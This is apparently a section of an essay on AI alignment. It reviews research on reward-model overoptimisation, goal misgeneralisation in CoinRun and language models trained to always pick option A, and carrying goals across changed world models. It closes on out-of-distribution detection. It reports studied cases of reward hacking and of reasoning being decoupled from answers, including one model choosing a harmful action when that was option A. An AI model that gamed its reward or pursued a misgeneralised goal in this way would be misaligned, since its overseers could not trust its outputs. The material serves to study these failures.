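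The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are the standard of quality. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length when they went beyond their data. This somewhat supports Gao and colleagues' example.

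### More data, newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's set-up on a larger scale to study how far a search can go before the learned measure misleads it, and how much extra data helps. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each size of proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they gave each proxy up to 8,192 answers to choose from on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached for any number of answers.

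This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, which treats the true values of answers as draws from a bell curve with spread σ, they prove that the gain over the starting model can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the amount of searching limits the gain. When K is large, the data limit it, and more searching can't help because the comparisons carry no information about the value of answers that nobody compared.

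The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%, and doubling its value at 300,000 would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. The slow growth is more certain than its exact form. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, almost as much as the square root's 99.2%, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The experiments also selected among finished answers rather than training the language model, and the gold standard was again a network instead of human judges. With those reservations, more data seems to widen the domain of a learned concept of quality only slightly.

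Updating the reward model during training has a similar limit. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model supplied the true scores, and a proxy learned to predict them. When the proxy learned from the numerical scores alone, reinforcement learning over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update brought the proxy back into line with the expert, but over-optimisation returned within another 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments lasted longer. The concept failed repeatedly because each update made it accurate only for the answers the language model was producing at the time.

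The errors also differ from one reward model to another. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the economic term "rent" for the part of the score that the gold standard doesn't support. The rent a language model gains depends on which features its reward model overvalues, so two developers who train the same language model with different reward models could see it go wrong in different ways.

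A score can also rise while quality falls because the measure was bad from the start, and such cases don't belong in this group. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions. Its reward climbed during training, while its accuracy on 320 questions it had not seen fell by 43 percentage points. It lost 141 correct answers and gained only 4. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal phrases, so they looked more like a lawyer's work. But the correlation between the reward and the truth stayed around zero throughout training, so the reward is better described as a bad measure than as one pushed past the domain where it worked.

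### Coins and cheese

In all these experiments, training raised the score, but the score stopped matching what people wanted. A system can also go wrong when its designers' measure is correct in every training case. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout the training data, the system may learn the one its designers didn't intend.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

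Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but gets little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. They think this is potentially more dangerous than a plain loss of ability, where the agent gets stuck or dies, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes.

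No concept failed in CoinRun. "The right-hand end of the level" is a definite place in the test levels, and the agent found it without difficulty. The agent had learned a goal other than reaching the coin from the start, but this didn't show in training because both goals earned the same reward. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right rather than, for example, to approach the wall beside the coin. The agents didn't ignore the coin entirely, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

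When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went to the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level, even slightly, means that training rewards one goal more than the other, but designers can only break links they have noticed.

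In another of Langosco's experiments, it is harder to say whether the agents pursued the wrong goal. They learned to navigate a maze to a yellow diagonal line, and then faced a maze that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. They went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had always been for an object that was both yellow and a line, so the training did not determine which property counted. As with Newton's "mass", two properties that had always occurred together were now separate. If the designers had never considered which one counted either, they may have had no intended goal that the agents could have missed.

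An agent can also overvalue something that was once only a means. In a third game, agents collected keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest they opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents kept collecting keys before opening the remaining chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a version of this game to check whether low rewards reflect a wrong goal or incompetence. In its test levels, agents could reach at most three chests, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys. The number of keys that agents carried rose and fell with the reward they lost, which suggests that they were competently pursuing keys.

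### Language models that choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A for one group of models and equally likely to be in any position for the other. Both groups were rewarded only for correct answers. They then tested all the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

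| Model | Training | Accuracy | Share of answers that were A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Mixed positions | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Mixed positions | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Always A | 31% | 94% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted and stayed accurate, but the Llama model in the table succumbed despite being one of the larger ones, so size alone didn't predict which models would succumb. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer and came from families that newer ones have since overtaken, so we can't infer from these results how often today's leading models would succumb.

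The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, which gives more insight into their choices than was possible with the CoinRun agents. Often the reasoning reached the correct number and the model then chose A anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a second language model acting as judge found this pattern in 66% of the answers, compared with 6% after training with mixed positions. A stricter check, which looked only at the final number in the reasoning, found it in 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures are well above the rates for normal training.

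These models had learned to choose A. They could still work out which answer was correct, so their concept of correctness had not failed. "Habit" may be a better word than "goal" for what they learned, since always choosing the same letter takes no planning. The habit appeared during training, so it was not simply a preference the models started with.

The preference for A also spread to questions unlike those in training. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 72–80% of the time, up from 24–32%. Mishra and colleagues then gave it a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, so it is weak evidence about the model's values in general, but swapping the options shows that their position drove the choice.

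Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the correct answers in mixed positions. Some went back to normal on the maths questions, but on the general-knowledge questions, two of the three copies of the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters still chose A about 84% of the time. A developer who checked a model only on the kind of question used to retrain it could therefore miss that the habit remained on other kinds.

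## Can a goal be carried over when the world model is replaced?

The agents that ran past the coin failed because their surroundings had changed. A system can fail in a similar way in familiar surroundings if it learns a better world model. Once the gas controller represents individual atoms, its goal of 300 kelvin refers to a quantity that its model no longer contains. For a gas in equilibrium, a physicist can supply a formula that computes temperature from the motion of the atoms. A general procedure would have to work for other goals and other pairs of models, and its users would need to know when to trust the result.

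### De Blanc's procedure

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis ("ontology" is his word for a world model). He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them. The agent can't evaluate any plan until it has a new way to compute its utility.

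A designer can avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, because replacing the world model doesn't change the sensors. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, tries to maximise the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the builders want the agent to change the world. A sensor reading is only a proxy for that change, and the agent may try to manipulate the reading.

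He looks for a translation instead, and limits himself to models with a finite number of hidden states. In such a model, each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. The old and new models have the same actions and the same possible readings. The procedure has four steps:

1. The programmers assign a utility to every state of the old model.
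2. They introduce two probabilistic maps. For each state of the new model, φ gives a probability distribution over states of the old one. The other map, ψ, goes in the opposite direction.
3. A search program adjusts both maps until each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. To imitate the new model, the program translates the starting state with φ, takes the action in the old model, and translates the result back with ψ.
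4. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

In step 3 the program minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ hold the old and new models' probabilities for the result of action x. A₀ and A₁ hold the two models' probabilities for sensor readings. D is the KL divergence, summed over all states.

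De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. In the best result from ten searches, φ matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It splits the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

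Other goals would translate less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and 0.496 to the middle one. The agent would value the middle square about as much as an even chance of success, although nobody had decided that it should.

The imitation is also imperfect. An agent that steps right from the second of five squares always reaches the middle, but the translated prediction gives the middle only a 28% chance and the next square a 72% chance. De Blanc's observation that translating there and back nearly recovers the initial information holds for the two ends, but a round trip from the middle square of five returns to it only 28% of the time.

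De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will improve it. The method takes too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous quantities, time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors have changed.

The procedure is also limited because it uses only the structure of the two models and ignores how programmers label the states. It preserves predictions, but a goal may depend on differences that don't affect them. Suppose the old model allows for two buildings, a hospital and a replica staffed by actors, and no action or reading can distinguish them. The programmers can still assign the hospital a higher utility. But exchanging the two buildings in both maps leaves the total divergence unchanged, so the search can't determine which building in the new model should inherit that utility.

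### When one category becomes two

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, assumes that both the old model and its replacement are imperfect, and asks what happens in the move from one to the other. He describes a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. In Newtonian mechanics, the features include mass and velocity. The environments are combinations of values at which relativistic and quantum effects make little difference, so the model's domain of validity is part of its definition. The distribution gives the probability of some features given others.

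A new model refines the old one if it covers at least the same environments and predicts at least as well. A map q takes new environments to old ones by leaving out details that the old model lacked. It need not cover every new environment, since some may have no counterpart. Armstrong calls a new reward function R* a refactoring of the old one, R, if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that does have a counterpart.

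Many refinements to a world model don't require a change of goal. Physicists can replace the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the space that molecules occupy. Temperature appears in both models, so the gas controller can keep its goal.

Suppose a system looks after a hospital ward at night and gets one point for each patient who is asleep. Its new model replaces "asleep" with two features: being still with eyes closed, and having a brain that is cycling through the stages of sleep. On every recorded night, each patient had either both features or neither. If the new reward gives *a* points for stillness and *b* points for sleep cycles, it agrees with the old one on all those nights as long as *a* + *b* = 1.

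| a | b | Ordinary sleeper | Sedated patient (still, no cycles) | Restless sleeper (cycles, not still) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The old goal determines only the sum. A system that can order sedatives would have no reason to give them to ordinary sleepers under the first three rewards, but it would sedate the whole ward under the last.

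Armstrong says a refinement splinters a reward function when there isn't exactly one natural refactoring of it. Without the word "natural", every goal would splinter, because a reward that counts all sleeping patients except the next one to arrive also fits every recorded night. "Natural" means roughly "simple", which probably rules out the last row of the table but not the first two. Armstrong admits that his definition relies on vague terms and suggests measuring degrees of splintering. In one of his physics examples, the total rest mass of Newtonian mechanics splinters in relativity.

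The order in which a system learns can hide an ambiguity in its goal. Suppose the ward system meets sedated patients while stillness is the only feature in its model. Its goal seems to carry over unambiguously as a goal about stillness, and that goal carries over again without trouble when the system later learns about sleep cycles. Only a direct comparison with the original nights shows that the goal could have been about sleep cycles all along. Armstrong therefore wants each new model compared with the training conditions as well as with the model before it.

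His condition can also be too strict. Suppose one in ten patients recorded as asleep was in fact sedated, and the old model didn't distinguish the two. Both kinds of patient then correspond to "asleep", so every refactoring gives them one point each. But the designers might have agreed only that such nights were worth one point per patient on average, which is also true if natural sleep is worth 1.1 points and sedation 0.1. His condition rules out those values, even though the equal scores reflect only a limitation of the old model.

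### Does a system ever abandon its model?

An online essay ranked the possible outcomes of a failed translation by danger. If the new goal bears no resemblance to the old one, people may notice that something is wrong. The essay ranked a new goal that looks like the old one with errors added as more dangerous, because the change is hard to detect.

One participant in the discussion that followed objected that the crisis might never occur. Suppose designers specify an agent's prior (its initial probabilities for how the world might be) and its utility function in terms of the same entities. Learning changes the probabilities but can't introduce entities the prior doesn't contain. The agent will either grow increasingly confused or find a way to explain its observations in the original terms. In both cases the utility function still applies, though perhaps not to what the designers intended.

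For instance, an agent whose prior contains only Newtonian particles could explain relativistic observations by supposing that a huge Newtonian computer simulates a relativistic world and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. If the agent's goal is to keep total mass constant, that goal is still well defined, but it is now about the particles in that computer and so is useless to the designers.

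The objection is right about agents with this design, but most current systems learn their representations from data, and nobody writes down in advance which entities those representations may contain. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* questions whether we should expect neural networks to have an ontology at all. If they don't, they have no old list of entities to keep, and there is no clear moment when a new list replaces it.

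But something close to the objection does hold for a reward model, which returns a score for any text, whatever the language model has learned since. The goal therefore never becomes undefined, even when the scores stop matching what people want.

If a system has no separate reward model at run time, and its goal depends on the same learned features as its predictions, further training can change both at once. Training then translates the old goal into a new one in a way nobody chose. This change might go unnoticed, whereas De Blanc's crisis would at least halt the agent.

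### Natural latents

Both de Blanc and Armstrong start with a pair of models and ask how to translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts can always be translated into any other model that makes the same predictions. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain a set of observations with hidden variables, or latents. The agents agree on the probabilities of everything they observe, but their latents may be quite different.

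Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space. They define two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. If the parts are two series of rolls of the same loaded die, the die's bias meets this condition.
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to determine the latent. We can work out the colour of a bicycle from any one of several small patches of a photograph of it.

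A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The theorem applies when Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. In that case, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Redundancy means that both parts contain the value of Alice's latent, so they share this information. Mediation means that Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts share, so it must determine the value of Alice's. To prove the converse, note that Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁ he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine it, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

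The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the more common result, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely at the start, knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the more common result to within about 0.12 bits.

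Temperature is the main physical example. We can precisely estimate the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from either of two chunks of it that are some distance apart. Given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are approximately independent, because the chaotic motion of the molecules has destroyed any other connection between them. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. Any other model that predicts the same things about the chunks, and explains what they have in common, must contain enough information to recover the temperature. In a model of individual atoms, for example, we can calculate it from their average kinetic energy. If the controller's goal is a function of temperature, the translated goal is the same function applied to the recovered value.

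The conditions fail at the limits of temperature's domain. A chunk of 100 atoms gives only a rough estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds only poorly. If X₁ is the matter in the vessel and X₂ is the radiation, and the two are out of equilibrium, there may be no common temperature to read from both.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. "Healthy" is a doubtful case, because a doctor can't infer overall health from each organ alone when a patient has excellent lungs and failing kidneys. Health might still be a natural latent if the observations are divided differently, such as into the same patient on two consecutive days, provided little changes overnight. The theorem also proves that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it. Someone would still have to work out which quantity in a network with billions of parameters corresponds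 to the temperature.

### Whose coarse-graining?

In *An ontology of representations: limits of universality* (2026), Margot Stakenborg accepts the theorem but doubts that the concepts people care about meet its conditions. She criticizes Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the physical world lends itself to certain short summaries and that many kinds of minds will arrive at the same ones. She argues that even describing the gas involves choices that nature doesn't determine.

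Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts arrangements of particles, but classical particles can have infinitely many positions and velocities. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into cells and count the cells. They choose the size of the cells, so entropy has no unique value. If they use the exact probability distribution instead, entropy never increases. Stakenborg concludes that the supposedly natural variables depend on the observer's decision.

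This argument works better against entropy than against temperature. Changing the size of the cells adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. Dunkel and Hilbert's preferred definition of entropy does change the temperature, but the difference is large only in cases such as magnetic spins, where the ordinary concept of temperature already had problems.

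Her point about choices applies more directly to the division into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on how to split up their observations, and temperature is a natural latent only if the chunks are large enough. An observer who splits a gas into chunks of ten atoms will not find it. Anyone who chooses large chunks will find the same quantity, so temperature isn't arbitrary, but a translation does depend on the scale chosen.

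Stakenborg also argues that physical theories don't fit together smoothly, partly because many of them meet at singular limits. Wentworth and Lorell mention general relativity and Newtonian gravity as a case where old concepts carry over. Stakenborg replies that, to make the limit connecting these two theories rigorous, physicists had to use Élie Cartan's version of Newton's theory, in which gravity is a curvature and not a force. Citing 2019 work by the philosopher Samuel Fletcher, she adds that whether one theory reduces to the other depends on which quantities one wants to preserve.

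A goal carries over to a new world model if it uses only concepts that translate into that model. A spacecraft's goal of reaching a certain orbit survives the move from Newtonian gravity to general relativity with a tiny correction. A goal of minimising the gravitational force on the spacecraft does not, because general relativity has no such force. Asking whether the Newtonian model as a whole translates would be misleading, since only some of its concepts do.

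### Do models learn the same concepts?

Even without a theorem, translation would be easier if capable systems tended to learn similar concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They had found that language and vision models represent matching texts and images more similarly as the models improve.

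Stakenborg accepts that this happens but explains it differently. People photograph and write about cars because cars matter to them. A model trained on the photographs and another trained on the texts will both pick up the structure of how people see and describe cars. Their agreement is then evidence about human-made data at a human scale. A model trained on simulations of quantum systems might learn concepts that correspond to nothing in the other two.

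A commenter on her post replied with their own results from a system trained on which items occur close together in time. A signal of this kind also worked across domains, from text to gene expression, and raised a score from 0.534 to 0.902, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The commenter argued that shared data alone wouldn't produce this. But a version with so little data that the system could memorise it showed no transfer. A commenter's unpublished numbers are weak evidence, though the experiment does address the right question.

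*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tests whether the convergence is real. It shows that common measures of similarity can rise with model size even if nothing has converged. Larger models represent each input with more numbers, which makes chance resemblances more likely. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which improves by chance when there are more pairs.

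Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They took 1,024 images with matching texts and compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. Then they shuffled the texts so they no longer matched the images, measured how similar the models looked by chance, and counted only similarity above that level.

After the correction, measures that compare all the images at once mostly lost their trend. The correlation between one such measure, centred kernel alignment, and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of close neighbours, which takes the ten images nearest to a given image in the vision model and counts how many of their texts are among the ten nearest to that image's text in the language model. More capable models increasingly match in which things they represent as most alike, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger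 and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and name the refined version after Aristotle.

Later work disputes how much the correction removes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the overall trend can disappear because of the way Gröger and colleagues corrected the maximum over layers, and that global convergence therefore remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, which Stakenborg could agree with, that models share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

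If the old and new models match only in which cases are neighbours, some goals will carry over better than others. To carry over a category such as "healthy", a developer could find a new patient's closest neighbours in the new model and check how the old model classified them. This would work for patients who resemble those in the records. To decide which of two very unusual patients is closer to health, the developer would need distances, and Gröger and colleagues found no reliable agreement between models on those.

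Scientific data can help test Stakenborg's explanation. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of molecules, materials and proteins also become more alike as they improve. People don't study molecules for the reasons they photograph cars, so an interest in everyday objects can't explain this. But scientists still chose what to measure or simulate and which theories to use. Agreement between representations may also be weak evidence of what they contain. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) draws this distinction and tracks agreement in geometry and in physics separately in 36 models with astronomical data.

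A system that acts needs a model of what its actions will do. Convergence among such models has been studied much less, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as largely unexplored. To carry a goal over, it would also help to know whether models still agree on cases unlike their training data. The study of matter includes unseen structures in its benchmark to test this. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from familiar inputs, where a translation between models is most likely to exist.

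### Inside and outside the old domain

Effective realists believe in what independent methods agree on. This gives them a reason to expect such a translation inside the old domain, and the reason doesn't depend on how neural networks learn. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss the test of agreement between methods, but it resembles their redundancy condition, because when several methods give the same viscosity, any one of them is enough to determine it.

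A better model also has to match the old one's successful predictions, so the two models approximately agree on the observations inside the old domain, as the theorem requires. If the old concept is robust there and also accounts for what the observations have in common, the new model must contain enough information to recover it. This argument combines two bodies of work that developed separately, and it covers only concepts that meet both conditions. Temperature meets them, but "asleep" and "healthy" may not.

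The argument doesn't support carrying a goal over outside the old model's domain. The old model's predictions fail there, so the two models predict different observations, and there may be no common quantity for a translation to preserve. Several translations can also work equally well inside the domain but differ outside it. Newton's "mass", for example, translates equally well into rest mass or relativistic mass as long as bodies move slowly.

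This is a reason to prefer Armstrong's partial map to de Blanc's complete one. In de Blanc's procedure, φ has to spread a total probability of 1 over the old states for every new state, even if none of them is a good match. If the controller's new model includes a vessel with matter at 300 kelvin and radiation at 900, φ will assign it some mixture of old temperatures, and the controller will compute a precise utility from that mixture. A large remaining divergence may warn the programmers that the match is poor, but the utility itself looks like any other. With a partial map, the programmers can leave that state without a value. De Blanc suggests something similar at the end of his paper, where utilities are given to only some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest. Effective realism supports giving utilities to only some states, but has no rule for generalising to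 the others.

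## Can a learned system tell when its concepts no longer hold?

A designer can leave some states without a utility only if the system recognises those states when it reaches them. A physicist could predict roughly where Newton's law of gravity would fail by knowing which quantity to watch, ordering the corrections by size and estimating a cut-off. A trained neural network has a rough counterpart to each of these, but none yet shows where a learned concept stops holding.

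### Parameter, series and cut-off

In physics, the quantity that shows whether a concept still holds is usually a distance or an energy. A neural network has many candidates for this quantity. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, consider diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step, one of the clearest cases. At high noise only the overall composition remains, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls, so the noise level orders features from coarse to fine. Language models have no such built-in order. It is also unclear what counts as "nearby" in a network. Two words may be close because they are neighbours in a sentence, have related meanings, or produce similar responses in the network.

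An ordered series of corrections does exist for idealised networks. The width N of a network is the number of units in a layer. If the weights are random and N is infinite, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Finite networks deviate from this curve, and James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner described the deviations as a series. As Greenspan and colleagues summarise it, a term that involves r outputs at once carries a factor of

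1/N^(r/2 − 1).

At a width of 1,000, terms with four outputs are a thousand times smaller and terms with six are a million times smaller. The corrections to Newton's law shrink in the same way at a distance of a thousand times r₀.

This simple order depends on the weights being independent of one another, as they are before training. When a network learns new features, its weights become correlated and the order gets more complicated. A more important limitation for goals is that the series measures how far a network is from an infinitely wide one, not how far an input is from the training data. A very wide network could have tiny corrections and still have a concept of health that fails for a new patient.

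A result by Jessica Howard and colleagues (2025) comes closest to an estimated cut-off. They studied an idealised model that learns from n examples with a noise variance of σ². Anything it might learn is a combination of patterns, each with a strength λ. Patterns with λ far below σ²/n hardly respond to the data. Theorists can average over them, much as they do with heavy particles, and record the net effect as a change in the noise. By a standard approximation, the model learns a fraction

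λ/(λ + σ²/n)

of each pattern. With a noise variance of 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the threshold is 0.0001. The model learns about 99% of a pattern with a strength of 0.01, but only 1% of a pattern with a strength of 0.000001. According to Greenspan and colleagues, the method predicts how errors shrink with more data on many real data sets.

This cut-off limits how fine a detail the model can learn. In particle physics, the energy of a collision also determines how fine a detail it reveals, so a limit on resolution is also a limit on the conditions where the theory holds. For learned concepts, the two limits can differ. For example, describing a patient from a country missing from the records may require no finer detail than describing the patients in them.

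### Scale-aware interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does by examining its internals. Greenspan and colleagues propose basing tools for this on the methods of renormalization. They want to find natural scales in a network, measure how much each feature matters at a given scale, and establish when it is safe to ignore fine detail.

A network's implicit cut-off is the finest structure it represents after training. Researchers impose an explicit cut-off when they choose a tool to study the network. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks the first one's activity down into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the list is short, it may include a single feature for scientists, which may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the list is longer. Ideally, the tool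 would stop splitting features where the network itself stops making distinctions.

Researchers want a guarantee that changing only the features left out of a coarse description of the network cannot alter a chosen output by more than ε. For the gas controller, the coarse description might consist of a few features related to temperature and pressure, and the output might be the heater setting. Researchers could test the claim by disturbing all the other features and measuring how much the heater setting changes.

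The paper reviews earlier results, many of them about idealised networks. It contains no such proof for a working language model and no new experiment. Greenspan and colleagues call on researchers to build a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting features from real networks. They acknowledge that guarantees may weaken outside ideal cases and that the tool may need too much computation to run on the largest models. They also warn about features that shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour, which physicists call "dangerously irrelevant".

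Even a complete guarantee would cover only the link between a network's features and its outputs. It might show that only the temperature features affect the heater, but it couldn't show that those features still correspond to a temperature once matter and radiation are out of equilibrium.

### Which details are noise?

Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira began developing this programme before the paper. Readers raised several objections to an online essay from that period, *Renormalization Redux*.

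One reader, a field theorist, asked what the regulator was. A regulator, such as a cut-off in energy, removes infinite results. Physicists can justify an energy cut-off because their theory holds only at lower energies anyway. The reader saw no equally clear choice for networks, and no justification for one. Someone replied that the ratio of depth to width might serve as a cut-off, or a property of the data might, but conceded that nobody yet knows how the two are related.

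Another reader imagined studying a tiger through chemical readings from every small volume of its body, shuffled into random order. A statistical theory might recover the tiger's average properties without revealing that it has organs. The reply compared networks to semiconductors, where physicists treat the regular crystal and distant impurities statistically but handle nearby impurities one by one. It is reasonable to hope that a similar approach works for networks, but this assumes that most of a network is more like a regular crystal than a body with distinct organs.

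A third objection, which bears directly on goals, is that removing noise requires deciding what matters, and nothing inside the network determines that. If a language model wanders off the subject and then returns to it, whether the digression was noise depends on what the reader wanted. Greenspan and colleagues accept something similar in their paper, where a feature is relevant only relative to the outputs researchers have chosen to preserve. For an artificial system with a goal, choosing those outputs is already part of stating the goal, so renormalization can't supply that part.

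### Statistical warnings

Developers can already use several statistical methods that need no theory of the network. One is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that are unlike the training data. Suppose the gas controller has two thermometers, one for the matter and one for the radiation. In its records, both readings vary around 300 kelvin with a typical deviation of 10 kelvin, but they rarely differ from each other by more than 0.5 kelvin. If the matter is now at 310 kelvin and the radiation at 290, each reading is ordinary on its own, but the difference of 20 kelvin is 40 times the usual maximum. A detector that has learned how the two readings vary together will raise an alarm.

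Another method is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random points, and compare their answers. Where the data determine the answer, the networks should agree. Suppose some copies of the system that must keep total mass constant have learned rest mass and others relativistic mass. They agree about slow bodies but disagree about fast ones, which is a sign that "mass" has become ambiguous. But effective realists trust agreement between independent methods, and networks trained on the same data are not independent. They may all learn the same shortcut. An ensemble of the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin could agree perfectly on going right.

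A system can also attach a probability to each answer and abstain when the probability is too low. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The threshold depends on what is at stake. If a correct action gains 1 point and a wrong one costs 9, acting with a probability p of being correct is worth

p − 9(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Developers calibrate a system on cases where they know the right answers, often by fitting a curve that converts its raw scores into observed frequencies. Nothing ensures that the same curve fits under other conditions.

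### Limits on detecting the unfamiliar

A detector has to learn from familiar data alone and then recognise unfamiliar data. Fang and colleagues studied when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They call detection learnable if there is an algorithm whose error approaches the lowest achievable error as the familiar data increase, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the problem allows.

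If familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap without restriction, no algorithm meets this standard. Suppose the controller's recorded readings range from 280 to 320 kelvin, and unfamiliar states can produce readings in the same range. The best detector rejects readings near 310 if the unfamiliar readings cluster there, but readings near 290 if they cluster there instead. The records are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the records can't produce the best detector in both.

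Detection can be impossible even when the data don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that standard fully connected networks can then learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital sensor meets this condition, but a system that relied on it might have to record nearly every possible reading, which is impractical for photographs. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

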